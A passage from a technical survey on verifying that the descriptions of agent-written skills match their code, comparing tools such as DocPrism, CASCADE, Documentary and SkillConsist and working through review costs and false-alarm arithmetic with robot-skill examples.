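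The saving depends on what the first check covers. The person who later reviews `clear_table` will rely on the docstring of `place_gently`, so the first reviewer has to confirm that the docstring is true wherever another skill might reasonably call `place_gently`, not just when it puts sponges on shelves. That takes longer than confirming that the code did its first job, and the reviewer may get through fewer than the 200 lines an hour assumed here.

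The approval also has to end when the code changes. Suppose the agent repairs three of the twelve skills every week. The reviewer then has to reread about 110 lines, which takes 33 minutes. If the descriptions are still true, the reviewer can usually stop there, because the skills that call the repaired ones rely only on the behavior described. If a repair makes a description false and someone corrects it, the reviewer also has to recheck every skill that calls the repaired one. If all ten composed skills call it, that adds 400 lines and two hours.

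An agent can write skills faster than a person can review them. Liu and colleagues' traffic agent added 145 skills in about 80 hours. If each were as long as the average of the twelve here, reading them all carefully once would take about 27 hours, not counting revisions. A team without that time could limit how fast the agent's new skills come into use, or have software do part of the checking.

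A library can enforce some of these rules automatically. It can store each approval with the version of the code that the reviewer read, and withdraw the approval when that code changes. It can also flag every skill that depends on a description someone has corrected. But if a technician fits the robot with a weaker gripper, the code doesn't change, so `lift_up_to_5_kg` keeps its approval unless someone thinks to check it again.

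## Checking that a description matches its code

A team that can't read every skill can have software compare each description with its code, and then read only the skills that the software flags. How much this helps depends on two rates. *Precision* is the share of flagged skills that really have a mismatch. *Recall* is the share of mismatched skills that the software flags. Researchers often combine the two into one score,

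$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is high only when both are high.

### Asking a model to compare them

The obvious check is to give a language model the description and the code and ask for any inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues tried this on 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 90% of the functions, and GPT-4.1 flagged at least 82%.

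Many of these complaints were about details missing from the documentation, and telling the model to ignore such details did not help. In a smaller trial on 52 Python functions, one prompt defined over-promises, contradictions and under-promises, and included an instruction not to report under-promises, but the model still flagged 98% of the functions.

Their tool, DocPrism, has the model fill in a form instead. The form has five parts, in a fixed order:

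1. a summary of the documentation
2. a summary of the code
3. whether the text describes anything that the code lacks, with an explanation
4. whether the code conflicts with the text, with an explanation
5. whether the text leaves out any of the code, with an explanation

An ordinary program then deletes the fifth answer and shows the rest to a developer, with the conflicting lines highlighted. The fifth question is there to collect the model's reports of missing detail. In another version, the model labelled each problem it reported by type, and the program deleted those labelled as under-promises. This version flagged 48% of the functions, partly because the model labelled some under-promises as contradictions. Adding the two summaries reduced the figure to 39%, and replacing the labels with fixed questions reduced it to 14%.

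The F1 score rose from 0.22 with the plainest prompt to 0.77 with DocPrism. That is a large improvement, but the trial contained very few mismatches. The paper's figures imply that only six of the 52 functions had one, and that DocPrism flagged seven functions and was right about five. (The paper gives the recall as 0.71, but five out of six is 0.83, and only that figure produces an F1 of 0.77.)

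The results on the 1,991 functions are more informative. DocPrism flagged 17% of them, and the researchers confirmed 211 of these reports and rejected 126, a precision of 0.63. The confirmed cases make up 11% of all the functions, which is a lower bound on the mismatch rate because nobody examined the functions that DocPrism did not flag. The functions come from well-known projects with human developers, so this figure is only a rough guide to model-written skills.

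Nearly half of the false reports came from faulty reasoning about the code or the text. Another 35% arose because the model lacked information about what a called function did. For example, one function documented as printing "bug information" prints the result of `info()`, which returns that information. The model flagged the function because it had no information about what `info()` returns. This problem would be common with composed skills, since most of their work happens inside other functions.

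DocPrism would probably flag `place_gently`, because the docstring mentions contact and no sensor appears in the code. But this would be partly a guess, because the model isn't shown the code of `move_held_object`, which might stop by itself when it meets resistance. DocPrism would be more likely to miss the problem in `set_glass_on_table`, where the only sign of the drop is a call to a function with a reassuring name. It also wouldn't report that `read_inbox` deletes messages, because it discards the one answer that would mention this. A version for skill libraries should report when a description omits that the code deletes, sends or buys something.

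### Checks at the moment of editing

DocPrism examines a finished function. When an agent repairs a skill, a checker can also compare the new code with the old. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, built a tool for this case. Let $M$ be the old code, $M'$ the new code and $C$ the existing comment. The change creates an inconsistency if

$$f(M') \neq g(C),$$

where $f$ gives what the code does and $g$ gives what the comment claims. A small classifier reads the comment along with the change and estimates whether this is so. Only the cases it flags go to a larger language model, which writes a new comment. Since most edits need no new comment, this division of labour made the whole process about 36% faster than using a language model for both steps.

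The classifier reached an F1 of 89.5%. Human raters judged 65% of the rewritten comments successful, so about a third of the repairs failed.

Accurate training data for this task is hard to collect. Earlier researchers gathered changes in which a programmer had edited a comment and its code together, and assumed that the old comment was wrong about the new code. Zhong and colleagues read 600 of these cases and found that the assumption was false in 274 of them, usually because the programmer had just added or removed some detail. The team then built a cleaner collection, for which three language models voted on whether each remaining case was a real inconsistency.

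Data of the older kind can also produce a tool that fails on ordinary code. Xu and colleagues tested C4RLLaMA, a model trained on such pairs. Its precision was 0.83 on pairs from the same collection, but it flagged all 500 of their own Java functions, with a precision of 0.08. This is probably because the training pairs put an old comment beside new code, a combination that never appeared in any finished version of the project. An agent in the middle of a repair does see this combination, so the problem may be less serious for checks made during editing.

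This kind of check suits `current_price`, where one repair added a stored price and made the word "current" unreliable. It can't help with `place_gently`, whose docstring was false from the start. A weaker gripper or a storage company's new default would not trigger it either, because neither involves an edit to the skill.

### Tests written from the description

A model that only reads code can be wrong about what the code does. Running the code avoids this, but needs good tests. When Kang and colleagues turned comments into tests, some tests failed because the tests themselves were bad. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, add a step to filter these out:

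1. A language model lists the behaviours that the documentation promises and writes a test for each.
2. The system runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, and the system runs the same tests on that.
4. The system reports a mismatch if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

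If both versions fail a test, the test is probably bad. A failure in only the new version suggests that the model wrote it badly, so the system no longer treats that version as reliable.

One mismatch the researchers found was in `startsWithAny`, a function in a widely used Java library that checks how text begins. According to the documentation, the function ignores the difference between capital and small letters, but the code does not. The comparison takes place several functions further down, and GPT-4.1-mini usually found nothing wrong when the researchers just asked it whether the code matched the documentation. A test that looks for "hell" at the start of "HELLO World!" fails on the real code and passes on a version written from the documentation.

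Kiecker and colleagues measured performance on 71 functions whose documentation developers had later corrected, and used the corrected versions as accurate examples. Treating any failed test as a mismatch found 41 of the 71 mismatches, with 27 false alarms. The full procedure found only 15, but with two false alarms. Both occurred where the documentation left something unspecified and the model made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code.

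The team chose this trade-off because developers tend to abandon tools that waste their time. Even so, precision fell in real projects, where an older model did most of the work and the documentation was often poor. Across nine projects, 30 of the tool's 74 reports were right, and 17 of those were minor. The team reported the other 13 to the developers, who have fixed ten. In one of these cases, the error was in the code rather than the documentation. A function for generating random numbers crashed when the minimum was very large.

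These tests check values in the computer's memory. `place_gently` returns no value, and a test of it would need to check where the object was when the gripper opened. A test could replace the robot with a stand-in that records its commands, but the record would show only a move to `surface + 0.02` and a command to open the gripper. Whoever wrote the test would have to know that the object is still in the air at that height.

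A physics simulator can measure the gap between the object and the target at the moment of release. The test requires them to be touching, so a 2 cm gap is a failure. On the real robot, a force sensor in the wrist would show that the gripper was still holding the object's full weight when it opened. A sponge is good enough for this test, so there is no need to risk breaking a glass.

CASCADE would then write a new `place_gently` from the docstring. If the robot has a command for reading a force sensor, the new version can stop at contact and pass the test, which confirms the mismatch. If there is no such command, the new version fails too, and CASCADE discards the test as a bad one. It would therefore not report a mismatch when the docstring describes something the robot cannot do.

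### Writing the code again from the description

CASCADE writes new code to check its tests. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, instead make rewriting the code the main check, much as Nazari and colleagues did for function names. They call a docstring equivalent to a piece of code if a given model can reproduce the code's behaviour from the docstring and the rest of the file.

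Documentary, a tool for improving docstrings, has a model write the function from its current docstring without seeing the original body. The same model then compares its version with the original. If it finds differences, it revises the docstring to cover them and tries again, for up to five rounds. If differences remain, it removes any statement that has no counterpart in the code and makes one last attempt.

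The method can catch omissions that the others miss. A model working from the description of `read_inbox` would write a function that returns the messages and leaves them in the folder. The comparison would show that the stored version deletes them. DocPrism would discard that finding, and CASCADE would seldom test for behavior the documentation doesn't mention.

However, an accurate description can still fail the equivalence test. A description of about 50 tokens usually can't contain enough detail to rebuild a long skill, so most good descriptions in the Agent Skills format would fail. For them, the list of differences is more useful than the pass-or-fail result, because someone can look through it for the few that matter to a user.

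Documentary also uses a model to judge whether two versions behave alike, since running them would require suitable inputs and a working copy of the project. Eghbali and colleagues checked its judgements on 238 Python functions that already had tests. Code written from Documentary's docstrings passed the tests for 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% for docstrings that the model wrote in one step. The tests confirmed 66.4% of the model's judgements that a docstring was equivalent, though a later passage gives this figure as 88.9% without explaining the difference. The model was GPT-4.1 nano, one of the smallest available at the time, and a stronger one would probably judge better.

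The docstrings did help a model predict what functions would do. Given a function's docstring but not its code, the model had to fill in 480 missing results from real tests:

| Docstring | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% |
| Written by the model in one step | 70.2% |
| Written by Documentary | 74.2% |

Most of the improvement came from having a model write a full docstring, and the repeated checking added four points. In a study with 11 programmers, Documentary's docstrings scored 3.8 out of 5 for helping them understand code, compared with 2.6 for the originals. The programmers took about six and a half minutes per task with either kind.

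One published docstring shows a limit of the method. The function it describes sets which websites may send requests to a server, and uses an empty list if nobody has specified any. Documentary's docstring describes this correctly but adds that the empty list means "allowing all origins". In the web library the function uses, an empty list normally allows none. The rewritten code also uses an empty list, so the mistake doesn't affect it and the docstring passes.

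This check can easily miss claims about consequences. The original docstring of `place_gently` would fail it, because a model working from that docstring would write code that reads a sensor. But "Gently releases the object 2 cm above the target" could pass, since the word "gently" doesn't have to change any line of the code. The same is true of "Safe for fragile glasses" in the docstring of `clear_table`.

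### Checks built for whole skills

The methods so far compare one function with its documentation. In an Agent Skills package, the same file can contain both claims about the skill and instructions that are part of how it works. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, start by separating the two:

1. A language model turns each passage into records of what the skill claims and what it does. Each record gives a condition, the thing affected, the effect and the place in the files where it appears. Program analysis and controlled runs add further records from the code.
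2. The system links related records, for instance when one step supplies the input for another. This gives one network of claims and one of behaviour.
3. For each claim, it looks for the steps that together carry it out. It then works in the other direction, looking for claims that cover each behaviour with a visible effect.
4. It reports matching parts that conflict, and any claim or behaviour that has no counterpart.

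The system must search every relevant part of the skill before it reports that something is missing. Without this rule, findings rose from 858 to 5,792, of which 5,039 were false.

Meng and colleagues tested the system on 633 skills: the 500 most downloaded from ClawHub, a public collection, and 133 from a set built to study attacks. It flagged skills with at least one mismatch at 87% precision and 89% recall. It was less accurate on individual mismatches, where 68% of its findings were right and it found 58% of the mismatches the reviewers had recorded. A skill counts as correctly flagged even if the stated reason is wrong, so a reviewer who checks only that reason could dismiss a skill that does have a problem.

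The reviewers found a mismatch in 259 of the 500 ClawHub skills, or 52%. He and colleagues found a far lower rate, 9.4%, but they counted only undisclosed behaviour that affected security. In most of the mismatches in the newer count, the skill doesn't do something its description says it does, or does it differently.

For `place_gently`, the system would record that the description claims release follows contact, while the code releases the object after moving it to 2 cm above the surface. To report a conflict, it would have to confirm that `move_held_object` doesn't stop at contact on its own. If it can't inspect the robot's control software, it leaves the answer as "unknown" and reports nothing. This is more careful than guessing, but a team using such a tool should also ask for the unknown cases.

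### Contracts, validators and retirement

Another option is to store more than a description. *SkillOps* gives each skill a contract with five parts: what must be true before an agent calls it ($P$, the precondition), what it does ($O$), what it produces ($A$), a validator that checks the product ($V$) and a list of known ways it can fail ($F$). A contract for `place_gently` could include the precondition that the object can survive a 2 cm drop, but someone would first have to notice that the code drops the object.

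The system gives each skill five scores from 0 to 1. They measure its successful use ($U$), its duplicates ($R$), how well its products fit the skills that need them ($C$), its failure rate ($F$) and whether it lacks a validator ($G$). With equal weights that add up to one, the health of a skill is

$$H = \frac{U + (1-R) + C + (1-F) + (1-G)}{5}.$$

Depending on the scores, the system merges, repairs or retires skills, or adds missing validators. It also passes a skill's risk on to the skills that depend on it.

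Suppose the robot uses `place_gently` often and always succeeds, and the skill has no duplicates and fits its callers. It scores 0.8, losing points only because it has no validator. If the system adds one that checks whether the object is on the target, the score rises to 1, but the docstring is still false. The system uses logs, data types and duplicate code, and doesn't compare the text with the code. A validator that read the force sensor would expose the fault, but only someone who already doubted the docstring would be likely to write it.

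In a simulated household, *SkillOps* completed 79.5% of tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. When it cleaned up a library for agents that search for skills, their success rates rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The researchers damaged some of the skills in six ways, such as duplicating them or removing validators. None of the six gave a skill a false description, so the results don't show whether the method helps when descriptions don't match the code.

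Other systems retire skills based on their results. On the same household tasks, *SkillForge* (2026) created 132 skills over 200 training steps and retired 32 that scored poorly. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) waits for enough evidence about each skill before deciding whether to retire it. After 310 comparisons, it kept one skill with a measured benefit of only 0.07 because the evidence indicated that the benefit was above zero.

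This approach doesn't require anyone to read anything, and it can remove a skill whose false description keeps causing failures. But it measures whether a skill is useful, and a useful skill can have a false description. `place_gently` would not be retired while the robot handled only sponges and blocks. Retirement can also discard good code, if a skill fails only because its description gets it chosen for the wrong requests. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, agents did better with faulty skills than with none.

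*Skill-V* (2026) revises skills instead of only removing them. It stores a statement of when each skill should work and corrects the statement when the outcome of a task contradicts it. A system like this could limit `place_gently` to sturdy objects, but only after the skill had broken a wine glass.

### Rewriting the description from the code

When a check finds a mismatch, the easiest repair is to have a model write a new description from the code. For `place_gently`, the model might write "Releases the object 2 cm above the target." The description is then true, and the *SKILL++* experiments suggest that rewriting can also help a router.

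Rewriting a description to match the code is risky because the code may be wrong. Documentary's prompts call the existing code "the correct implementation", which is reasonable for a tool that documents code as it stands. But `book_if_all_free` checks only the user's own calendar, so its new description would be "Books a meeting if the user is free, and invites everyone." Although that description is accurate, the user still doesn't have the function they asked for, which books a meeting only if everyone is free.

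Rewriting the old docstring also removes the only sign in the library that the code fell short, so every check in this section would then pass the skill. A safer system would keep the old text and ask someone to decide whether to change the code instead. This matters most when the text came before the code, as in *Code as Policies*, and much less for Voyager's descriptions.

The new description can be wrong too, especially if the model that writes it also checks it. For example, a full stop in the LILO library's code stands for any letter, but GPT-3.5 apparently read it as punctuation and described some of the functions as working on text "separated by periods". If GPT-3.5 tested such a description by Documentary's method, it could write the same full stop in the new code. The two versions of the code would then match exactly, and the wrong description would pass.

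A different model might catch the mistake, unless it shared the misreading. Running the function would be more reliable, because a single word with no full stops would show that the description was false.

### Why half of the flags can be false

Even a good check produces many false alarms when most descriptions are accurate. Suppose a library has 1,000 skills, of which 110 have a mismatch. A checker flags 80% of the mismatched skills and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

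| | Mismatched | Accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 89 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 801 | 823 |

Only half of the flags are right, because there are eight times as many accurate skills to raise false alarms about. In general, if a share $\pi$ of skills is mismatched, and the checker has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $a$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

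Kiecker and colleagues measured CASCADE's precision at 0.88 when half of the functions had a mismatch and 0.39 when one in ten did.

Published results can look better than they should for the same reason, since about half of the skills in Meng and colleagues' test had a mismatch. The next table applies the rates from these studies to the library of 1,000 skills, using only the ClawHub results for the second and third rows. The rates come from different kinds of code and different definitions of a mismatch, so the comparison is rough:

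| Check | Mismatches flagged, out of 110 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented checker | 88 | 89 | 50% |
| SkillConsist | 96 | 129 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro with a plain prompt | 72 | 240 | 23% |
| CASCADE | 23 | 34 | 40% |

When the invented checker flags a description, the chance of a mismatch rises from 11% to about 50%. That is high enough to justify having a reviewer read the code, but not letting a model rewrite the description unsupervised. If automatic rewriting worked as often as it did for Zhong and colleagues, it would fix about 57 of the 88 flagged descriptions that are mismatched. It would also replace the 89 flagged descriptions that are accurate, and could make some of them worse.

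Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to judge each function that DocPrism flagged, even with the suspect lines highlighted. At that rate, reviewing 177 flagged skills would take between 15 and 44 hours, half of it spent on accurate descriptions. A reviewer who doesn't have that much time should start with the skills that could do the most damage, regardless of the checker's order.

The check makes a mismatch less likely in the 823 unflagged skills, but about 2.7% of them still have one. That rate may be acceptable for a skill that formats reports, but the code is still worth reading for a skill that handles glass or deletes files.

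A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 177 flagged skills would leave 70 real mismatches and 9 false alarms. But the two checks together would miss 40 of the 110 mismatches.

It makes sense to combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as a model that reads the code and a simulator that runs it. Two checks that use the same model won't be independent, and neither will two that can't inspect the code inside `move_held_object`. For `place_gently`, the model could find that no sensor appears in the code, and the simulator could measure the 2 cm gap under the sponge.
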